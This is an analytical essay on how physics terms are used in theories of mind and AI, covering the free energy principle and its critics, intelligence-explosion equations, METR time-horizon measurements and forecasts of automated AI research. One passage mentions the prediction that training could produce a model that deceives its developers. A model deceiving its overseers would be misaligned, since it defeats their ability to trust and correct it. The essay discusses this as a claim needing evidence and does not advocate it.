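Suppose a mouse hears a rustle, which a cat might have caused. The mouse has a generative model, meaning a set of probabilities for hidden causes and for what each would produce. The model puts the chance that a cat is near at 20 percent. It gives a rustle a 90 percent chance if there is a cat and a 10 percent chance if there isn't. The total probability of a rustle is then

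0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the model, which here is −ln 0.26, or 1.347 nats. This statistical measure need not involve a feeling of surprise. By Bayes's rule, the mouse should now put the chance of a cat at 0.18/0.26, or 69 percent.

Variational free energy gives a score to any belief the mouse might hold instead. If o is the observation, s is a possible cause and q(s) is the probability the mouse now gives that cause, then

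F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s)/p(o, s)]

= −ln p(o) + Σ q(s) ln [q(s)/p(s|o)].

Here p(o, s) is the probability of the cause and the observation together, and p(s|o) is the probability of the cause given the observation, which Bayes's rule gives. The sum in the second line measures how far the belief is from p(s|o). It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise.

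| Belief that a cat is near | Free energy (nats) | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (unchanged) | 1.863 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 1.427 | 0.080 |
| 69% | 1.347 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.471 | 0.124 |

With only two possibilities, the mouse could calculate the surprise directly. But 30 causes that may each be present or absent have more than a billion combinations, and calculating the surprise means adding up a probability for each one. Adjusting a simpler belief to lower F avoids that sum. Machine-learning researchers use the same shortcut.

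A better belief can lower free energy only as far as the surprise. To lower the surprise without changing its model, an animal has to change what it senses. If the mouse moves and the rustling stops, the surprise falls to 0.30, because the model gave silence a 74 percent chance. Friston calls this combination of perception and action active inference.

Critics asked why animals don't sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston and two colleagues replied in 2012 that an animal whose model includes regular meals would find hunger surprising. That answer is consistent, but the explanation then depends on what the model predicts, since a model that predicted darkness would explain staying in the room just as well.

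### What it shares with thermodynamic free energy

In thermodynamics, free energy is a body's energy minus the product of its temperature and entropy, measured in joules. At a fixed temperature and volume, it tends to fall until it reaches its minimum at equilibrium. Dividing by kT (Boltzmann's constant times temperature) and replacing each arrangement's scaled energy, E/kT, with −ln p(o, s) gives the variational version, which is the average of −ln p(o, s) minus the Shannon entropy of the belief. For the mouse's best belief, this is 1.964 − 0.617 = 1.347 nats.

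The two quantities therefore have the same form, and one theorem shows that equilibrium minimises the first and Bayes's rule minimises the second. However, they measure different things. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) state in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that variational free energy is not the free energy of statistical mechanics. The entropy in their formula describes uncertainty about the outside world, not disorder in the brain, and minimising variational free energy usually reduces the entropy of the internal states.

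The analogy between variational and thermodynamic free energy is formal, so physics does not guarantee that variational free energy falls. Under the second law, a body at fixed temperature moves towards lower thermodynamic free energy, and an animal that reached the minimum would be dead. But an animal can keep a bad belief, and so keep its variational free energy high, without violating any physical law.

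### From persistence to inference

To extend the theory beyond brains, Friston needed a way to separate a thing from its surroundings. He used the Markov blanket, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of variables. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

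For example, if we know both of a parent's copies of a gene, also knowing the grandparents' copies doesn't help us predict which one the child will inherit. Friston divides the blanket of a living thing into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. Friston and colleagues suggest that in a cell, these are the surface membrane and the protein filaments beneath it.

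Their argument then has five steps.

1. Anything that persists keeps returning to a limited set of states, so over a long period each state has a stable probability. Human body temperature, for instance, stays close to 37 °C.
2. Random disturbances push the system away from its usual states, so its own dynamics must tend to bring it back to more probable, less surprising ones. If body temperature followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, 38 °C would carry 2 nats more surprise than 37 °C, and cooling down would remove them.
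3. If the system is a distinct thing, it has a Markov blanket.
4. For each state of the blanket, there is a most likely internal state and a set of probabilities for the external states. An observer can pair the two and treat the internal state as encoding a belief about the outside.
5. Under this pairing the belief is always correct, so free energy equals surprise. The internal and active states tend to lower surprise, so the system behaves as if it were minimising free energy by perceiving and acting.

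In the fourth step, the observer interprets the inside of the system as inferring the outside. The "generative model" is now just the record of how often the whole system is in each state. Friston and colleagues point out that the labels can also be switched, so that the outside appears to infer the inside, as if a burrow had beliefs about the mouse living in it.

They also acknowledge a mismatch with ordinary variational inference, which works by reducing the excess of free energy over surprise. In their argument, that excess is zero from the start. They answer that the system's most likely path matches that of a Bayesian filter, an engineering method for tracking a changing quantity. The match is useful for building simulations, but it does not show that the system contains beliefs, just as a ball falling according to Newton's equations does not show that the ball solves them.

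### The principle and the theories built on it

Friston and colleagues call the free energy principle almost tautological. Many theories in biology, by their account, address what things must do in order to exist, whereas theirs addresses the question "if things exist, what must they do?" They compare it to the principle of least action in mechanics, which is not a guide to throwing a ball. They accept that data cannot refute the free energy principle as mathematics, though data can refute a generative model that a researcher proposes for a particular animal.

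The comparison with mechanics is fair, but the free energy principle lacks an equivalent of the separately measured force that a physicist puts into the principle of least action. If a researcher infers an animal's generative model from its behaviour and then uses the model to explain that behaviour, the argument is circular unless the model also predicts something new.

Process theories describe how a brain might carry out the inference. According to predictive coding, each layer of the cortex predicts the activity of the layer below, which sends back the error. Suppose the prediction is 20, the signal is 26, and the signal's variance is twice the prediction's. The estimate should move a third of the way to the signal, from 20 to 22. Experimenters can look for cells that signal the error of 6, and failing to find any would count against predictive coding.

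Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, also treats active inference as falsifiable, but notes that some researchers find its predictions too similar to those of other theories. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, note that neither predictive coding nor active inference depends entirely on the principle's mathematics, though both draw "intellectual and rhetorical support" from it. That support is weak, because the principle is a truism about everything that persists. It gives no reason to believe in error-signalling cells, and finding such cells would not confirm it.

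### Gaps in the proof

Although data cannot refute the free energy principle, its proof can still contain errors. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that Friston and colleagues had used two non-equivalent definitions of a Markov blanket. In one, the inside and outside do not influence each other directly, while in the other, they are statistically independent once the blanket's present state is known.

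To see the difference, suppose the blanket is a coin flipped every minute, and the inside and outside each copy the previous flip with 90 percent accuracy. They never influence each other directly. But the present flip gives no information about the previous one, so even given the present flip, the inside and outside agree 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they were independent.

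Biehl and colleagues also gave a counterexample to a central lemma in Friston's 2013 version, that a system's motion can always be rewritten as a descent on free energy. Later versions added a condition that rules out certain circular flows across the blanket. Biehl and colleagues showed that this condition, together with the first definition, prevents the sensory states from directly influencing the inside, so it is doubtful that these states sense anything. They left open whether the argument could be repaired, and noted that models that simply assume an agent minimises free energy are unaffected.

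Aguilera and colleagues examined the simplest systems that could meet the principle's conditions, those with weak, linear influences between their parts. The conditions held only in a narrow range of cases, in which the system and its environment affect each other symmetrically. Living things and their environments rarely do, since light affects an eye far more than the eye affects the light.

Their second objection is more damaging, because it applies even when a blanket exists. The free energy formula describes the average motion of all systems that share a given blanket state, whatever their histories, and that average can be badly misleading about any one of them. In one of their examples, the system spirals towards a resting point while the average motion points away from it. They compare this to saying that organisms maximise fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what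 a particular organism will do next.

Supporters conceded part of this. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) said the critique had improved their understanding of the principle but argued that it misread how surprise and free energy are related at their minima. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) found the derivations "largely correct" and agreed that the usual formulation does not suit certain simple systems. Another reply, *On Bayesian mechanics*, cites proofs that, in a broad class of systems, the probability of finding at least an approximate blanket approaches 1 as the system grows. If so, blankets are too common for having one to be a sign of life or mind.

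The main repair replaces states with whole histories, called paths. In the coin example, the inside and outside become independent once we know all the earlier flips. Friston and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the inside and outside do not influence each other directly and their random disturbances are independent. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) accept that such systems generally have no blanket in the older sense, and say that a blanket indicates one possible way of dividing a system in two, "and nothing else".

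The path version answers the objection about definitions. It helps less with the objection about averages, because it describes the most likely path, and a system stays close to that path only when random disturbances are small. It also allows more systems to count as having blankets. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, which finds moving blankets, correctly labelled the parts of a simulated cell, but also those of a burning fuse and a row of swinging steel balls. The algorithm is a promising way to analyse data, but it has little to do with minds.

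### Are Markov blankets real boundaries?

In "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues argued that Friston and his supporters had mistaken a statistical device for a real boundary. Pearl's blankets belong to a model and depend on which variables the modeller includes. In the example of inheritance, the parent's genes form a blanket but not a physical boundary. If the modeller adds the language each person speaks, the genes no longer form a blanket, because a child can learn a language from a grandparent.

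The criticized papers do make this move. *Multiscale integration* says that a cell has a Markov blanket, "its plasmalemma", or cell membrane. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) claims to show that every living system has one. A membrane may well work as a blanket, but researchers have to measure the dependence between inside and outside to find out.

In October 2026 John Pearson, of Los Alamos, published such a measurement on a simulated chemical system in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026). In the simulation, two substances react and diffuse, forming spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the substances and die. If simple physical systems generally have blankets, these spots should be good candidates. Pearson took about 96,000 observations of spots from 500 snapshots, comparing the average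 concentration in a spot's core with that in a ring just outside it. Pearson measured dependence by mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are independent.

| What the observer knows about the boundary | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of both substances across it | 0.130 |
| Concentrations of both substances on it | 0.061 |

Knowing the concentrations on the boundary removed only about a fifth of the dependence between the two sides. Knowing the flow made the dependence 73 percent stronger, because the flow depends on the difference between the sides. Similarly, two coin tosses are independent, but anyone who learns that they matched can work out one from the other.

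A thicker boundary did work. When Pearson included a surrounding band about as wide as a spot's radius, the dependence on what lay beyond the band was at most 0.005 nats. But an even thinner band was enough for disks of the same size in the gaps between spots. This control is the best part of the study because it shows that the separation comes from diffusion in general, not from the spots in particular.

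Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, which is the pattern a supporter of the free energy principle might hope for. It also correlated at 0.93 with a simple measure of how far a spot was from the average shape, and the equations that produce the spots contain no inference, so a free energy that behaves this way is not evidence of a mind. Pearson could not define an absolute thermodynamic free energy for the same spots without further assumptions, because one of the reactions cannot run backwards.

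The study covers one regime of one chemical model, uses one average for the inside and another for the outside, and analyzes each instant separately. Its results therefore count against the claim that thin physical boundaries are generally Markov blankets, but they do not test the version of that claim based on paths.

### Predictions about cultured neurons

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested a process theory on living cells. They grew neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. Each second, a computer switched two hidden sources on or off at random and sent pulses through 32 of the electrodes. Half of these electrodes followed source 1 with a probability of 75 percent and source 2 otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. The task resembles picking out two voices at a party.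 Each culture had 100 sessions of 256 seconds.

Over the sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others to source 2. Isomura and colleagues fitted a model whose connections change to lower free energy, using only the first 10 sessions, and used it to predict the other 90. In 30 experiments, the predicted connection strengths stayed within 4 percent of the later estimates. The model also predicted more than 80 percent of the responses in the last session.

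They also tested how drugs affect learning. In the model, a neuron's firing threshold corresponds to its prior belief that a source is on. Simulated networks with a prior of 20 or 80 percent, instead of the correct 50, learned poorly. So did real cultures that received diazepam, which makes neurons less excitable, or bicuculline, which makes them more excitable. The poor learning in the cultures is not very surprising, since many theories would predict that such drugs disrupt learning.

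The forecasts are better evidence because they cover data not used to fit the model. However, the researchers estimated the connection strengths by fitting the same kind of network to the recordings, rather than measuring them directly. Every session also repeated the same sequence of pulses, so the forecasts were not tested on new stimuli. To credit free energy in particular, one would want evidence that the model forecasts better than a rival learning rule or a simple extension of the trend in the first 10 sessions.

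That comparison matters because Isomura and colleagues show that the cost function of their network, which has a fairly standard learning rule, is mathematically identical to a variational free energy. More generally, any system that minimises a cost under uncertainty can be described as making Bayesian inferences. Any success of the network therefore supports the ordinary description of it, without beliefs, as much as the Bayesian one. A 2025 review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the experiment the most direct evidence yet that cultured neurons perform variational inference. The experiment is good evidence for this model of these cultures, but despite the title of Isomura and colleagues' paper, it cannot validate a principle that Friston, a co-author, regards as beyond refutation.

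### Contests between theories of consciousness

Some neuroscientists now organise contests in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on what each theory predicts. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* (2025) reports the best-known completed contest, which tested two theories by studying 256 people. The results challenged both theories, neither of which was based on the free energy principle.

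Friston's active inference is one of three theories in another contest, the University of Amsterdam's *INTREPID*. The second is Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the cause-and-effect structure of a system such as the brain. The third, neurorepresentationalism, is also based on prediction. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (August 2026) described the contest as ongoing. It also trained simulated agents and found that lowering their free energy went together with some measures of integrated information, so some findings might support both active inference and integrated information theory.

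One of the contest's experiments uses the blind spot, the part of each eye's view where the retina has no receptors. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* explains that, as a result, part of the visual cortex receives no direct input from that eye. Integrated information theory implies that this should change how space looks around the spot, even without stimulation. The two prediction-based theories imply instead that the brain's model should use the available evidence to compensate.

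A related study concerns people with blind areas caused by damage to the visual cortex. *Protocol for measuring the effects of cortical scotoma on visual space perception*, published in November 2026, says that a consistent shift in judged distances in one direction would favour integrated information theory, and no systematic shift would favour active inference. None of the three theories predicted a shift in the other direction, so that result would count against all of them. Active inference's prediction is easier to satisfy, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real shift, and a theory that doesn't address blind areas would also predict no shift.

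## 2008–2026: Explosion, optimization power and resistance in AI risk arguments

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Each machine could then design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In physics and chemistry, many explosions are reactions whose products set off more of the same reaction. The comparison therefore suggests a mechanism and raises the question of how strongly each step contributes to the next.

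### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, made the comparison more exact in 2008. In a nuclear reactor, each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions. The reaction grows if k, the average number of fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, ran with k at about 1.0006, and its reaction doubled roughly every two minutes. Yudkowsky suggested that each self-improvement by an AI might likewise lead to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, or 1.0006.

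The two cases look alike at first. After 1,000 rounds, one initial improvement leads to about 0.5 improvements per round if the average is 0.9994, and 1.8 if it is 1.0006. After 10,000 rounds, the numbers are 0.002 and about 400. This arithmetic explains well why a small change in feedback could matter a great deal, and it applies to any process whose output feeds back into it. Fermi's group could count neutrons as they built the reactor and predict which layer would take k past 1, but nobody has a rule for counting "improvements". Such a rule would have to cover both a new training method and a slightly faster line of code.

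### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky also proposed a measure of optimization power in 2008. It starts by ranking all possible outcomes by how much the optimizer wants them. The next step is to find the share that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved, and then

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

Reaching the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes takes 10 bits, and reaching the best 1 in 2,048 takes 11. An advantage of the measure is that outcomes only have to be ranked, but it also requires a baseline, which is a set of possible outcomes and the probability of each without any optimization. Someone who rents the best of the 1,024 flats advertised in a city scores 10 bits. If we count only the 64 flats the person could afford, the score falls to 6 bits, although the person and the flat are the same. For an AI that can affect the whole world, it is much harder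 to say which outcomes to count. A single result is also not enough to distinguish skill from luck, since the winner of a lottery with 14 million tickets scores almost 24 bits.

"Conservation of expected evidence", which Yudkowsky named in 2007, sounds even more like physics, but it is a theorem of probability. If H is a hypothesis and E a possible piece of evidence, then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E).

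For example, the mouse that thought there was a 20 percent chance of a cat should raise this to 69 percent if it hears a rustle and lower it to 2.7 percent if it doesn't. The chance of a rustle was 26 percent, so the average of the two later beliefs, weighted by their chances, is 0.26 × 69 + 0.74 × 2.7, or about 20 percent. This equals the present belief because the cases with and without a rustle cover every possibility.

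The theorem rules out a common kind of bad argument. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a seventeenth-century critic of witch trials. The prosecutors took an evil life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, reasoning that witches try to appear virtuous. Nobody with consistent probabilities can count both as evidence of guilt. The word "conservation" adds nothing to the proof, but it is harmless because a quantity provably stays fixed.

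### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance,

or dI/dt = O/R. Here optimization power is the effort that people, or the system itself, put into making the system more intelligent, weighted by how good that effort is. It is not Yudkowsky's number of bits. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The equation has the same form as Newton's second law, in which acceleration is force divided by mass.

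Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities, and works out how the growth of intelligence depends on recalcitrance. If a system's own effort rises in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, the equation can give infinite intelligence at a finite time. In the table, intelligence starts at 1 and the unit of time is arbitrary.

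| Effort | Recalcitrance | Equation | I at time 0.5 | I at time 0.9 | I at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | dI/dt = 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Proportional to I | Proportional to I | dI/dt = 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Proportional to I | Constant | dI/dt = I | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Proportional to I | Proportional to 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 2 | 10 | Infinite from time 1 |

The equation is compatible with every row, so any argument for an explosion needs evidence about effort and recalcitrance. In an earlier forum post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, Benthall wrote that Bostrom comes closest to defining optimization power when he relates it to recalcitrance and the rate of change, and called this "an empty definition". For example, if a laboratory doubles its effort and progress stays the same, one can always say that recalcitrance has doubled.

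One reply to the post was that optimization power is a good informal concept as long as nobody takes it too literally. Benthall also grants that the equation is useful "for explicating intuitions". That defence is fair, because the equation reminds readers to ask how hard further progress will be as well as how much effort goes into it. But if the equation only illustrates possibilities, it can't show that a rapid explosion is likely.

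Benthall tried to settle the matter for one measurable ability, prediction. A system that predicts by Bayes's rule can improve its calculations only until they are perfectly accurate and run as fast as its hardware allows. After that, it needs better hardware or more data from outside. This is a good objection to an AI that becomes superintelligent by rewriting itself on one computer. It matters less for an AI company, which continually buys chips and collects data for its models, and it leaves open how far today's systems are from the limits.

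In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued more broadly that long periods of accelerating growth are rare and that anyone predicting one needs strong evidence. Good ideas usually get harder to find. By one estimate, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall when one necessary step, such as building a chip factory, can't be sped up as much as the rest. These are good reasons to expect rising recalcitrance, but they don't show that it will rise faster than the effort AI systems can supply. Thorstad also objected that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess, but that depends on how one measures performance.

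### The shape of a curve on an ordinal scale

Chess players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of 10 to 1 (counting a draw as half a win), and one rated 800 points above has odds of 100 to 1. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a program whose rating rises steadily is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning. According to a blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, machine design is likely to show the kind of diminishing returns seen in chess. By the post's calculation, if intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it rises barely faster than linearly. But whether returns are diminishing depends on the measure used, as it does in Thorstad's objection.

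An ordinal scale allows even more freedom, because scores can be relabelled in any way that preserves their ranking. Suppose the best system scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years. Relabelling the scores as 2, 4, 8 and 16 turns the straight line into an exponential curve. Relabelling each score x as 1/(5 − x) gives 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, a curve that goes to infinity in the fifth year. So a claim that intelligence will grow exponentially, or explode, requires measuring intelligence on at least an interval scale.

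Poincaré tested theories of utility by checking whether their conclusions depended on an arbitrary choice of scale. The same test separates the sound claims in AI risk arguments from the others. "AI will design chips better than any engineer by 2028" passes because relabelling the scale of intelligence doesn't change the date. The claim that AI will go from matching an average researcher to beating the best one within six months also passes, and it is enough to express the worry behind the intelligence explosion without any units of intelligence.

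Two popular charts show how much the choice of scale matters. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on about 50 benchmarks, and for leading models it has risen roughly in a straight line, with a steeper slope since 2024. The time horizon, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time, and it has risen exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that these are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, because the ECI correlates well with the logarithm of the time horizon. Lewis also shows that if the horizon is treated as an amount of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at 293 minutes, to Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later at 719 minutes, would be larger than all earlier progress in AI put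 together.

The objection also applies to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". People can measure the resources, mainly computing power and data, but whether the claim is true depends on the scale used for intelligence. It is true by definition on a scale that adds one point for each doubling of resources. Raising 2 to the power of those points gives another scale, on which intelligence is proportional to resources. Altman cited scaling laws in support, but these relate resources to a model's prediction error, not to its intelligence.

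### Turner on suggestive names

In 2024 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, warned colleagues that suggestive names such as "optimization pressure" can lead people to accept conclusions that nobody has argued for. Turner drew on a 1976 article by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had mocked colleagues for giving part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND and then believing that it understood. McDermott suggested renaming it G0034 and seeing whether the claim that it understood was still convincing.

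The same remedy works for terms borrowed from physics. In training, an algorithm repeatedly changes a model's numerical parameters to reduce its errors or increase its reward, and researchers can record every change. "Optimization pressure will push the model to deceive us" sounds like a law of mechanics, but rewording it as "These changes to the parameters will produce a model that deceives us" makes clear that it is a prediction and needs evidence about the task, the reward and the model. Experiments may well provide that evidence, so Turner's warning is a reason to look for it rather than to assume such predictions are false.

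### The returns parameter r

Researchers who model AI progress have found a partial way around the problem of measuring intelligence, which is to measure efficiency. If a new version of an AI system does the same work on half the chips, its efficiency, A, has doubled. This is a ratio scale. Ord describes how the models connect it to research, starting from an equation economists use for technology in general:

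dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β is larger the faster new ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, L equals the available computing power, C, times A, and so

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, growth is exponential if λ equals β, and it accelerates if λ is larger. The returns parameter r is λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. In words, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, when effort grows steadily. When r is above 1, a doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the next round of effort. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

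Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about seven and a half years. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last. So an r above 1 doesn't have to mean a sudden jump, and progress could be fast for years even if r is below 1.

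Ord objects that these equations treat feedback as instantaneous. Designing and training a new system takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If efficiency grows each generation by the square of its current value, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but efficiency is still finite after any finite number of generations. It can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generations keep getting shorter. In 1985 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff imagined computers that double their speed in two years, then in one, then in half a year, with infinitely many doublings by the end of the fourth year. This can't happen if training always takes at least, say, a week. Ord adds that probably nobody who uses these models expects a real infinity. The argument usefully corrects the mathematics, but growth as fast as the sequence above would still be worrying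 for a society.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put r above 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, also writing for Forethought, used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress would slow at the bottom of that range and accelerate sharply at the top, so r is a meaningful quantity, but nobody yet knows its value well enough to tell which would happen.

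One reason for the uncertainty is that AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and the supply of it has grown along with their numbers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. One version of their model implied that they can, but the version that accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models implied that they can't. In that case, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips, even with r above 1.

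Two researchers at METR (2026) likewise put the question in terms of the strength of feedback, in a July note on a paper they wrote with seven economists. They find that the most uncertain link is how much improved models speed up the discovery of better algorithms. They call their numerical estimates "very loose", but say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In September the writer Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that research is getting harder, that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and says he could be wrong. His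 estimate is useful because it gives a quantity and a threshold, so new data can count against it.

### What a time horizon measures

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to each model's chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α).

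Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and α describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With h at 8 hours and α at 1, the model succeeds on half of 8-hour tasks and 80 percent of 2-hour tasks. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can replace someone for a working day.

The trend correctly predicted out of sample that horizons would keep growing, but its rate was much too slow. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Continuing at that rate would have given roughly 3 hours by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that models were still improving rapidly but were becoming harder to measure.

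Time horizon estimates for individual models are less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly all of the original tasks. METR's November update added much longer tasks. Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

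Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon of the best models at the start of September was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing models of similar capability reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. Critics replied that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead. Even so, gaps this large show that a horizon depends on the tasks as well as the model, so one can't simply apply it to a different kind of work.

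### The forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", originally used time horizons to predict when AI would take over coding at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it was unclear what horizon would be long enough, or even whether any finite horizon would be. So they began extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers instead, which is closer to what they want to predict.

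In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a central estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Unlike a benchmark score, this evidence bears directly on feedback. But "twice as fast" partly means that ECI scores rose twice as fast, so the estimate assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much the conclusion depends on that assumption.

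In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. They reported this failure and moved their forecasts earlier. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

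Their methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. The earliest date comes from the model that had just failed, using only the few runs that matched METR's estimate. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gives a date before the end of 2027 without assuming any further acceleration. The forecast for 2027 could therefore come true even if r is below 1, which makes it more robust than the explosion equations. The forecast for what follows depends much more on feedback. Several of the methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so their dates are not fully independent.

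Lifland and colleagues define AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather have only them than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Because the definition compares two options, it doesn't require a unit of intelligence. But no company will face exactly that choice, so outsiders will have to judge from evidence such as how much of the research still depends on people.

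## 2020–2026: Scaling laws, conserved quantities and phase transitions in neural networks

The scaling laws that Sam Altman cited relate a language model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it learned from, and researchers can measure all three. AI companies use these equations to plan expensive training runs. Physics terms have a firmer basis in this research than in arguments about an intelligence explosion, though some still imply more than the measurements support.

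### Kaplan's power laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average surprise, −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 3 nats predicts about as well as someone guessing evenly among 20 tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They found two power laws,

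L = (N_c/N)^0.076 and L = (D_c/D)^0.095,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. The first law applies when there is plenty of data and the second when the model is large enough. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

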